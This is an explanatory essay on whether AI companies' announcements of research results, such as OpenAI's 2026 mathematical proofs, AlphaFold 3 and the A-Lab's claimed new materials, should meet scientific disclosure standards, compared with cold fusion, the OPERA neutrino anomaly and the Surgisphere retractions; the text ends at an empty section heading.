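# Should AI companies' claims of research breakthroughs meet scientific disclosure standards before release?

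## What scientific disclosure requires and how AI companies announce results

AI companies now use AI to do research. They usually announce the results, which include mathematical proofs, findings in biology and record test scores, on their own websites, often before anyone outside the company has checked the work. Researchers disagree about whether such claims should first meet the standards that other scientists face. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a large batch of proofs without explaining its procedure or how often it had failed. "This would never pass peer review," the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). Later that month, by contrast, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematical scientists hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, wanted OpenAI to release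 a proof that it was still holding back. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mastodon, the group said that the machine check OpenAI had been waiting for was complete, so there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

The two complaints are similar, since Marcus objected to what OpenAI had left out and AGMAI to what it had withheld. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to release significant results "as soon as possible" and to document them much more fully. These requests conflict when documentation takes time. A disclosure standard, meaning a rule about what a researcher must check and make public when announcing a result, has to settle which checks and documentation justify delaying a release.

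### The ordinary rules of scientific publishing

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who look for errors, ask for missing evidence and advise on whether to accept it. This catches many wrong or unsupported claims, but reviewers rarely redo the work, and their approval doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct.

Review is also slow. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that five to six months usually pass between the submission deadline and publication even at the leading AI conferences, which are quick by academic standards. This delay can make research on AI products outdated. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. Participants had used three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o,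 and OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are still needed because otherwise the only checks on these systems are the companies' own.

Evaluations become less relevant as the tested model ages, which is a fair reason to publish them quickly. A proof doesn't go out of date, so the case for publishing it quickly is instead that other people working on the same problem need to see the argument.

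Researchers in many fields get around the delay of peer review by posting a preprint, a manuscript made public before review. A preprint still gives a full argument, or a description of methods and data, that outsiders can challenge. A company blog post may contain none of that. AGMAI notes that mathematicians customarily post the preprint, submit it to a journal, and then give talks and answer colleagues' questions. They are also expected to understand their own argument and take responsibility for it.

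Replication means repeating work to see whether the same result comes out. The requirements vary by field. A biologist needs the materials and the protocol. Someone who doubts an AI test score needs the model, the questions, the exact prompts and the settings. A mathematician can replicate a proof by following it, which is partly why mathematicians have managed with so little documentation of how they find their results.

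Priority is the recognition that goes to whoever first found or published a result. It gives researchers a strong reason to announce early, and it obliges them to cite the work they built on. A company gains more than professional credit, because a famous result also advertises its product.

Conflict-of-interest statements tell readers what an author stands to gain, or whom the author has worked for, and leave readers to judge. Baack and colleagues, who study how AI companies advertise their models, declare that Bohacek once worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies they analyze. In company research, the conflict is often too obvious to need declaring. In June 2026 two OpenAI employees, Jeremiah Li and Andrew Ho, posted a preprint describing GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genomics and related fields for testing AI models, and OpenAI promoted it in a blog post. The science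 newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)* covered it under the heading "OpenAI grades its own homework". A high score for an OpenAI model on GeneBench-Pro therefore needs more outside checking than the same score on somebody else's test, although the conflict doesn't make the test bad.

Mathematicians can also use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every logical step of a proof written in it. Lean matters a great deal in the cases of 2026. In a process called formalization, a person or, increasingly, an AI system rewrites both the statement and the argument in Lean, leaving no gaps for a reader to fill. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and nobody has to trust the author. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original mathematical question.

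### Five questions a standard can ask

People who call for "scientific standards" may be asking for quite different things. Five questions distinguish these demands, and the following sections use the same questions to assess every case.

1. Is the result correct? A proof can go to specialists or to Lean. A laboratory finding needs an experiment, and a test score is only as good as the test's answer key.

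2. Is it new, and does it credit earlier work? A correct proof can fail here. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported in August 2026 that an OpenAI proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space hinged on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Steven Miller and a collaborator, which the proof presented as its own.

3. How did the company obtain it? The answer is a process record: which model, which prompts, how much time and money, how much human help. It should include the attempt count, the number of problems the system tried, failures included. Ten solved problems out of twelve and ten out of ten thousand give mathematics the same ten theorems, but they say very different things about the machine.

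4. Can outsiders repeat it? Checking a finished proof is one kind of repetition. Getting the system to find the proof again is another, and it requires access to the system.

5. Does the publicity match the evidence? OpenAI's first press release for the batch that included the ball-packing proof said its problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company changed the wording after mathematicians pointed to recent work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, told Howlett that OpenAI's own mathematicians had done their best with attribution in the paper, and blamed a "big PR machine" for the rest.

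*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the builders of 24 automated research systems had made public. The builders had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which someone would need to reproduce a particular run. The same share reported any method for checking that a finding was new. The sample is small and mostly from AI research itself, and the study's coders agreed less well about novelty checks than about released files. Still, the results suggest that builders who release their code may not have released everything others need to check their findings.

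The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because an announcement like OpenAI's says both that a theorem is true and that a machine is good at finding theorems. Marcus cares about the second claim. He asked how the system was trained and whether it produced each proof in one go or worked back and forth with Lean, because without those details nobody can tell whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. He thinks it might be a step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers are easy to verify. His remark about peer review is surely right for a paper about the AI system but doubtful for one about the theorem, since referees of a mathematics journal don't normally ask how the author found the proof.

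### Three meanings of "before release"

"Before release" can mean before a company announces a result, before the manuscript appears and outsiders can read the argument or the data, or before the model becomes available for anyone to try on their own problems.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both announced results before publishing the details. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model whose training had begun on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The manuscripts came out on October 6, while the model was still unreleased. The gap was far longer at Google DeepMind. The company announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, and Scientific American reports that more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

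Checking a result before announcing it would burden outsiders the least, because they have nothing to examine when a company announces a result without a manuscript. OpenAI said it spoke early because the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians and it wanted to give the field time to prepare. That reason has some merit. A doctoral student would want to know that a machine had already solved their thesis problem, though they would want even more to see the solution.

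Holding back the manuscript has a bigger drawback, because the people best placed to find an error or a missing citation mostly work outside the company and can't start until they have the text. AGMAI objected to this kind of delay in late October. But publishing everything at once burdens readers. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group that urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the October release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship.

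Access to the model matters mostly for the third and fourth questions. A reader can verify a proof without using the system that wrote it, but testing the company's claims about the system is much harder from outside. A company may have commercial or safety reasons for keeping a strong model internal.

### How much AI companies publish

In 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford University researcher who studies how science is done, drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing company later found to have falsified data. Stanford researchers then examined 47 health "unicorns", start-ups once valued at more than $1 billion. Ten of the 18 that were still unicorns had no highly cited medical papers, nor did 12 of the 29 that no longer were, Healthcare Dive reported. The researchers warned investors and patients about "stealth research", data that a company generates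 internally and never submits for peer review.

In July 2026 Ioannidis and his team applied the same idea to AI in a bioRxiv preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. Xu (2026) described the work in the newspaper China Science Daily, in *Over Half of AI Startups Have Never Published a Research Paper*. The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a publication only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, which suggests that the company did a substantial part of the work. That left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints.

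More than half of the companies had no qualifying papers. In 2025, the whole group produced about one in a thousand AI papers. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

The headline figure is less damning than it sounds, because a start-up can be worth a billion dollars by selling software built on other people's discoveries and may have no research to write up. The count also excludes Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, as well as blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their research. The OpenAI figure is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI plainly does research and makes scientific claims. But that figure also counts only papers under one authorship rule, so it doesn't measure everything the company has disclosed.

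A count of papers also can't explain why AI companies publish so little. Xu collected some guesses from other researchers. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed to incentives: a drug company can publish a finding and still hold a patent on it, whereas an AI company that discloses a technique often gains little. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave an often-cited example, Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added that start-ups work much faster than universities, where peer review can take months or years, so many AI companies publish blog posts and technical reports instead. These explanations are plausible, and they would call for different remedies, but the study doesn't test any of them.

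Ghosh also questioned whether journal publication is the right measure. He cares whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to verify the work and build on it, so by his test a blog post published with its data is better than a journal article published without it.

### What companies put in their announcements

Baack and colleagues examined the material that Ioannidis's team had left out. They collected the announcements of 139 AI models released in 2025 by 11 prominent builders. Eight of the builders were companies, such as Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other three were organizations that were more independent or research-oriented. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark (a standard set of test problems for comparing AI systems) mentioned in the announcements, and found 231.

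If announcements are to serve the purpose of scientific papers, readers should be able to compare models, but mostly they could not. Only one builder used each of 146 benchmarks, or 63.2% of the total, and 89 of those appeared in only one model release. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in just under half of the announcements. Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

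Two findings bear directly on the first and fifth questions. First, AI developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they then tested their own models, and just over half of those 36 dated from 2025. Second, companies kept citing a test after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the test's appearances in the announcements came after that estimate, which apparently did little to change how companies promoted their models.

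Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work more as flexible "narrative devices" than as standardized measurements. The fragmentation supports this conclusion, but the motive is their interpretation, since a company might also choose an unusual test because its model does something unusual. They also assume that results have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases, which they acknowledge they couldn't measure with one year of data. They deliberately excluded research papers and model cards, the technical documents that often accompany a release, so a company that looks careless in their data may have reported more elsewhere. Readers also can't tell from an announcement which tests the company ran but chose not to mention.

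## Results made public before review in other sciences

Like AI companies, researchers in other sciences have announced results before their peers reviewed them. Two chemists announced a claim about nuclear fusion in 1989, and a team of physicists announced a measurement in 2011 that seemed to contradict Einstein. In the first four months of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers posted more than 6,000 preprints about the disease. These researchers released very different amounts of evidence.

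### Cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the University of Utah announced at a press conference that Stanley Pons, chairman of its chemistry department, and Martin Fleischmann, an electrochemist from the University of Southampton, had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, and it normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann had passed an electric current through a small cell of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen.

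The university's press release began, "Two scientists have successfully created a sustained nuclear fusion reaction," and included Fleischmann's description of the heat as "so large that it can only be attributed to a nuclear process". It gave no figure for the heat, no neutron count and no result from a control cell filled with ordinary water. The university compared the experiment to a freshman chemistry exercise but did not identify the electrode's metal, which was palladium. The release did mention that the university had filed patent applications, and it listed a telephone contact for commercial matters. The findings were due to appear in the scientific literature in May.

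Robert Sachs, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that announcing by press conference instead of in a journal "makes you suspicious". The equipment was cheap, and laboratories around the world tried to repeat the cold fusion experiment within hours. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) recounts that a couple of postdocs at Caltech started for fun, and that the effort ended up occupying a nuclear astrophysics facility for months. Two months after the announcement, Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* reported that scores of groups had results, more of them negative than positive.

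The US Secretary of Energy requested an official assessment, which the Energy Research Advisory Board published in November as *Cold Fusion Research* (1989). The panel had visited laboratories and held five public meetings, but its most damaging point came from a calculation that anyone with the reported heat and neutron figures could have made without building a cell. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, the known reactions produce tritium or helium in a fixed proportion to the heat. One watt of heat should come with about a trillion such atoms every second, and many of the reactions should also release a neutron. Pons and Fleischmann had reported about a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed.

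Most laboratories had found nothing, and the panel judged the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". It advised against special research programs but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments, and it didn't declare every claim disproved. Even the strongest supporters said the effect came and went for reasons they couldn't explain, so they could dismiss any failed replication as "merely not working for unknown reasons". The panel put American spending on cold fusion experiments at several tens of millions of dollars. By then Utah had opened a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991. The Department of Energy took up the question again in 2004 (Greco, 2021, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*).

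People often cite cold fusion as proof that peer review should come before publicity. Review probably would have helped, because referees would have asked for the control cell and for the heat and neutron figures side by side, though they wouldn't have repeated the experiment. A preprint with those figures and a full description of the cell would have brought most of the same benefit sooner.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

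Neutrinos are almost massless particles that pass easily through rock. In 2011 physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, were sending a beam of them through the ground to OPERA, a detector 730 kilometers away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. An international collaboration of about 160 people ran OPERA, mainly to study how neutrinos change from one type to another, but the detector could also measure their speed.

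The team could not time each neutrino's trip directly, because protons struck a target at CERN in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, and any proton in a pulse might have produced the neutrino that OPERA later detected. The team therefore recorded the shape of each proton pulse, added the pulses together, and worked out how far to shift the resulting curve in time to match the arrivals in Italy. With 16,111 detected neutrinos, the best match had them arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have.

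In a September preprint, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) described the beam, the detector and the statistical method in detail. They gave the distance to within 20 centimeters and tabulated the delays in the timing equipment, with an estimated error for each source. The German national metrology institute had independently checked the time link between the two sites. They also cited evidence that seemed to conflict with their result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies, while OPERA's measurement differed from it by about 25 parts in a million.

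The team estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error (from the equipment and method) of 7.4 nanoseconds. Given these errors, the result was a six-sigma effect, which would arise by chance about once in a billion tries. But that calculation covers only the errors the team had thought of and estimated correctly.

Adam and colleagues worded their preprint cautiously. They titled it only as a measurement of velocity and called the result an "anomaly". In their conclusions, they said they would keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects", and added: "We deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation of the results."

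CERN (2011) used similar language in its press release of September 23. It said that the data "appears to indicate" a speed above that of light, and that independent measurements were needed to refute or establish the effect. It called a change to Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation. Antonio Ereditato, OPERA's spokesperson, said that day's seminar was "intended to invite scrutiny from the broader particle physics community". But Dario Autiero, who was to present the result, said in the release that "we place great confidence in our results". CERN also used the seminar to publicize the result to the world's press, webcasting it and taking journalists' questions on Twitter.

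According to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), several of OPERA's 30 group leaders opposed going public before further checks, which might have taken several months. They wanted to time the arrivals using a different signal from the detector and have someone independently repeat the statistical matching. A majority voted to publish, but about ten senior members kept their names off the preprint. Caren Hagner, one of the ten and leader of the Hamburg group, objected that "there are so many things that people outside can't check".

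Outsiders tried to find an error. Ereditato said in the CERN Bulletin's *Touching base with OPERA* that the team was answering many interesting suggestions amid an "avalanche of emails", but he told Physics World that nobody outside had produced a "smoking gun". In October and November, CERN sent much shorter pulses, about three nanoseconds long, so that OPERA could match each neutrino to its own pulse. OPERA recorded twenty usable neutrinos, which also seemed early. This resolved the worry about the statistics. Because the new measurement relied on the same faulty clock as the old one, it did not confirm the accuracy of OPERA's timing, although CERN reported that it did.

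While the beam was off for the winter, the OPERA team found the fault itself by remeasuring how long a timing signal took to travel down an 8.3-kilometer optical fiber to the detector's master clock. In their revised paper, Adam and colleagues report a delay 73.2 nanoseconds longer than they had measured in 2006 and 2007. An improperly connected optical cable let less light through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock therefore lagged and stamped every arrival too early. An oscillator in the clock was also running slightly fast, which made neutrinos seem later and partly offset the first error. After correcting for both, the team found the neutrinos early by 6.5 nanoseconds, less than the measurement's uncertainty.

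In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighboring experiment with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had arrived when light would have. By June, OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, quotes the physicist Matthew Strassler, who praised the detective work but asked why OPERA hadn't made these checks before announcing its result. The question is fair, because the team traced the fault between early December and mid-February, roughly the delay that the dissenters had asked for. Hagner was right that outsiders couldn't find the fault, since readers of the preprint couldn't inspect an underground connector. But publishing brought in other experiments with separate clocks, which more internal checking might not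 have done. Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's research director, gave part of the credit to cooperation between teams that normally compete.

In late March the collaboration's board held votes of no confidence in its leaders, Ereditato and Autiero, over the episode. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group and had also declined to sign the preprint, told Physics World that 55% had voted against Ereditato, short of the 67% needed to remove him. Both men resigned anyway. *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* (Commissariat, 2012) reports Stanco's explanation that many members felt Ereditato hadn't made it clear that the result was preliminary. Stanco said the team had "a duty to be more careful with our language" when it spoke to journalists. Ereditato maintained that it was right to release an "uncomfortable" result for scrutiny and then look for the error.

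### Preprints and reviewed papers in the pandemic

OPERA was a single, extraordinary claim, but the pandemic gave researchers a chance to see how ordinary preprints fare. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, with the versions that journals later published. They studied 184 pairs in detail, some about COVID-19 and some not. They used software to compare the abstracts, but a heavily rewritten abstract can still make the same claim, so four people also read each pair and marked changes in meaning.

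A main conclusion changed substantially between preprint and publication in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts (about 15 papers) and 7.2% of the others (about 7 papers). Only one of the 184 published papers contradicted its preprint. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes, such as a softer or stronger conclusion, and the figures and tables mostly stayed the same.

Brierley and colleagues concluded that researchers can use preprints with some confidence. That seems right for papers like the ones they studied, but those papers were unusual. Only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints on the two servers had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, when the study period ended, and those in the sample had typically done so in 19 days. The sample could not include preprints so bad that every journal would reject them. Brierley and colleagues also point out that their study does not isolate the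 effect of peer review, because the changes between preprint and publication may have come from colleagues' comments or the authors' own second thoughts.

A conclusion that review leaves unchanged may still be wrong, and the best-known scientific scandal of the pandemic involved papers that reviewers had passed. On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study by Mandeep Mehra and three colleagues, who reported higher death rates among hospital patients treated with the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. The data, which supposedly covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's authors. Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial.

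Readers soon noticed figures that didn't make sense, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking where the data came from. Surgisphere refused to give its full dataset to independent auditors, citing confidentiality. On June 4, Mehra and the two other authors from outside Surgisphere retracted the paper. The same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere data.

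Two of the world's leading medical journals had thus published papers whose reviewers had never examined the underlying data. Limited access to data isn't unusual. Brierley and colleagues found it in 38% of their sample, with little difference between the preprints and the journal versions. A preprint server would have been no better than *The Lancet* at catching the problem. Requiring authors to let someone independent inspect the data before publication might have stopped both papers.

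### What separates the cases

Disclosure helps most when readers can check all the evidence in what is published. Utah's press release left out figures that would have exposed the problem, and Surgisphere withheld records that an auditor would have needed. OPERA was far more open, but its error was in hardware that only insiders could access. Mathematics should be easier, because a written proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. The case for posting a proof early and letting others look for mistakes is therefore stronger than OPERA's case was. But outsiders can't use the proof to check a company's claims about how its AI found it, just as OPERA's readers couldn't check the hardware.

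The total money and time spent checking a claim depends on how many people check it. A cold fusion cell was cheap, so many laboratories built one, and together they spent tens of millions of dollars. Few teams could test OPERA's claim, and those that did already had detectors in place. The number of claims also matters. After OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, even modest checking of each one added up to a great deal of specialists' time.

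Someone also has to bear the consequences if a claim is wrong. The University of Utah hoped to profit from cold fusion patents, while other laboratories and taxpayers paid for most of the testing. In the neutrino case, theorists wasted some effort on explanations and the people who had announced the result lost their posts, but nobody outside physics had to act on it. The Surgisphere papers were more dangerous because doctors and health agencies had reason to act on them at once. The case for independent checks before release is strongest for claims that call for immediate action, and much weaker for a surprising measurement or a theorem that people can safely ignore for a few months.

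Careful wording doesn't always prevent a result from being overstated. Adam and colleagues wrote a very cautious conclusion, but headlines around the world still announced faster-than-light particles. They referred to unknown effects in general and didn't name the checks that some of their own colleagues wanted to finish first. A team that publishes a doubtful result to have it tested could list the checks it has not yet made, which would give readers more information than the word "anomaly".

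## Company papers that went through journal review

Reviewers of an AI company's paper may never see the material behind its claims, just as the reviewers of the Surgisphere papers never saw the underlying data. In 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how biological molecules fit together, although one reviewer had asked for the code and never received it. In 2023, *Nature*'s reviewers had approved a paper reporting dozens of new materials from a robotic laboratory that drew on DeepMind's predictions. The researchers no longer say that the materials were new to science. In 2025, the journal's reviewers got the Chinese company DeepSeek to explain more about its R1 model than it had explained in its preprint.

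### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, the previous version, predicted these shapes. DeepMind let anyone download its code and trained model, and other researchers adapted them to design new proteins and to predict how several proteins assemble. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, a class that includes most drugs. This made it commercially valuable, and Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was already using it to look for drugs.

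*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Outsiders could run the model only on a website, for non-commercial purposes and at most ten times a day. Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody could properly test the paper's claims this way. The website didn't accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how they bind was one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who signed the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code. Nearly 50 other researchers had endorsed the letter by May 11.

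*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal tries to make code available but accepts exceptions after weighing many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases it asks authors for a substitute such as pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a programmer still has to turn into working software. Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that writing that software would take months, and they doubted that anyone could fully confirm that it performed like the original.

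Biosecurity is a reasonable concern with a tool that models how molecules bind to proteins, but Skipper didn't say what danger AlphaFold3 posed. DeepMind had explained that a website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting its business, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

*Nature* also addressed the question in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024). The lab of James Fraser, who had signed the open letter, replied that outsiders still couldn't reproduce the paper's figures. The lab dismissed as a "canard" the argument that companies will stop publishing unless journals relax their rules. That argument has some merit, because researchers learned more from a paper with pseudocode than they would have from a bare product announcement. But DeepMind could have released the same text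 as a preprint, as an opinion piece in Undark suggested, and nobody would then have assumed that reviewers had been able to test the model. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, and likewise said the level of disclosure would have been fine for a company website.

DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on November 11, 2024. Anyone can download it for non-commercial use. The code can't make predictions without the weights, which are available only on request to scientists with an academic affiliation. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, put the wait for approval at two to three days. These terms let academics run the tests that Dunbrack could not, but a chemist at a rival drug company still can't run them.

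The outcome reflects worse on the journal than on the company. A reviewer repeatedly asked for the code without success, but within weeks of the public criticism, DeepMind promised to release it. *Nature* had the most leverage before the paper came out and could have made releasing the code a condition of publication.

### The A-Lab's 41 new compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its team included researchers from Google DeepMind. The team mostly used the Materials Project, a public database, to choose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and cross-checked them against a similar DeepMind database.

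For each target compound, software trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then recorded the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Other software used the pattern to identify the compounds in the product. If the target made up half of the product or less, the system could generate another recipe and try again.

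In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted over 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Soon afterward Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems" (Chemistry World, 2024). Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, read his comments and suggested that they analyze the data together.

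Their main objection was that the A-Lab had mistaken known materials for new ones because it overlooked disorder. In table salt, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate in a regular grid. Potassium atoms can replace some of the sodium atoms at random, leaving the grid itself regular. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and it is very common.

Standard calculations put a definite atom on every site in a crystal, so they can't easily represent a site that is, say, 30% potassium and 70% sodium. They replace the random mixture with an ordered, repeating arrangement. This structure differs from that of the known, disordered compound, so a database search finds no match and the compound looks new. But when a laboratory heats the ingredients, the metals may well mix at random and produce the known compound.

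X-rays can often distinguish the two, because an ordered arrangement usually adds peaks to the pattern or changes their heights. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Palgrave, Schoop and their co-authors looked for such evidence in the A-Lab's products. One target was a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen in which each metal had its own sites. It should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's pattern had none. The atomic spacing instead matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, with three parts magnesium to one part nickel, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years.

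Five other products were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In some of these cases, the A-Lab would have needed another kind of measurement besides X-rays to prove its claim, even if it was true, because tin and indium scatter X-rays in much the same way as antimony.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Three of the compounds were already listed in the main database of known inorganic crystals. In half of the cases, the A-Lab's model fit the measured pattern too poorly to be evidence for the structure. Some products had more than one of these problems.

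The A-Lab paper's critics had to reconstruct its measurements from graphs in the supplement, and they didn't claim that their own interpretations were definitive. They argued that anyone who reports a new material must show why known materials can't explain the evidence equally well, and the A-Lab paper hadn't done that. To make this argument, they didn't need to prove what every powder was.

DeepMind's much larger set of predictions had the same weakness. In a separate *Nature* paper in November 2023, the company reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed almost 385,000 as the most stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, picked ten of these at random and traced each to a known crystal structure, usually a more symmetrical one. More than 41,000 entries contained radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, making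 many of them impractical as materials. The two chemists welcomed the method but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful.

Ten compounds are a small sample, but Cheetham and Seshadri also examined the symmetry of the whole list. Its four most common symmetry types, which covered about a third of the entries, all lacked a center of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one. They attributed the difference mainly to the calculations' tendency to place atoms in ordered arrangements. DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. That suggests many of the predictions are useful, but it doesn't show how many of the others are ordered versions of known materials.

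### How the A-Lab paper changed

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a human could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This helps explain the crude analysis, but not why the title called the materials "novel". As *Chemistry in Australia* pointed out, publication in *Nature* also gave the laboratory's unaided conclusions undeserved authority.

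The formal correction came more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Their original title does not readily support that reading.

Szymanski and colleagues also removed one compound because the A-Lab's training data had included it by mistake, leaving 40 claimed successes. They then analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36, while the other four were inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis. The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge in it that earlier researchers had reported the same or closely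 related compositions for many of the targets, and they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

On these terms, the authors and their critics mostly agree about novelty, but they still seem to disagree about some of the identifications. The authors now say that in all 36 cases they could explain the X-ray pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues thought that known compounds could explain many of the same patterns. The remaining result is that the A-Lab can often make a compound without having seen a recipe for it, which is a useful result about automation but less exciting than 41 new materials in 17 days.

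The original reviewers seem to have had less excuse than those who reviewed the Surgisphere papers. Palgrave noticed the problems soon after publication, and his team later based its analysis on graphs from the paper's supplement. A paper that combines robotics, machine learning and crystallography needs reviewers from all three fields, and a reviewer who knew disordered crystals well might have kept the novelty claim from being published.

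Corrections also spread slowly. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of robotic laboratories, repeats the figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets. The A-Lab is still running. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, it now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, which leaves people with far more results to check.

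### What DeepSeek told its reviewers

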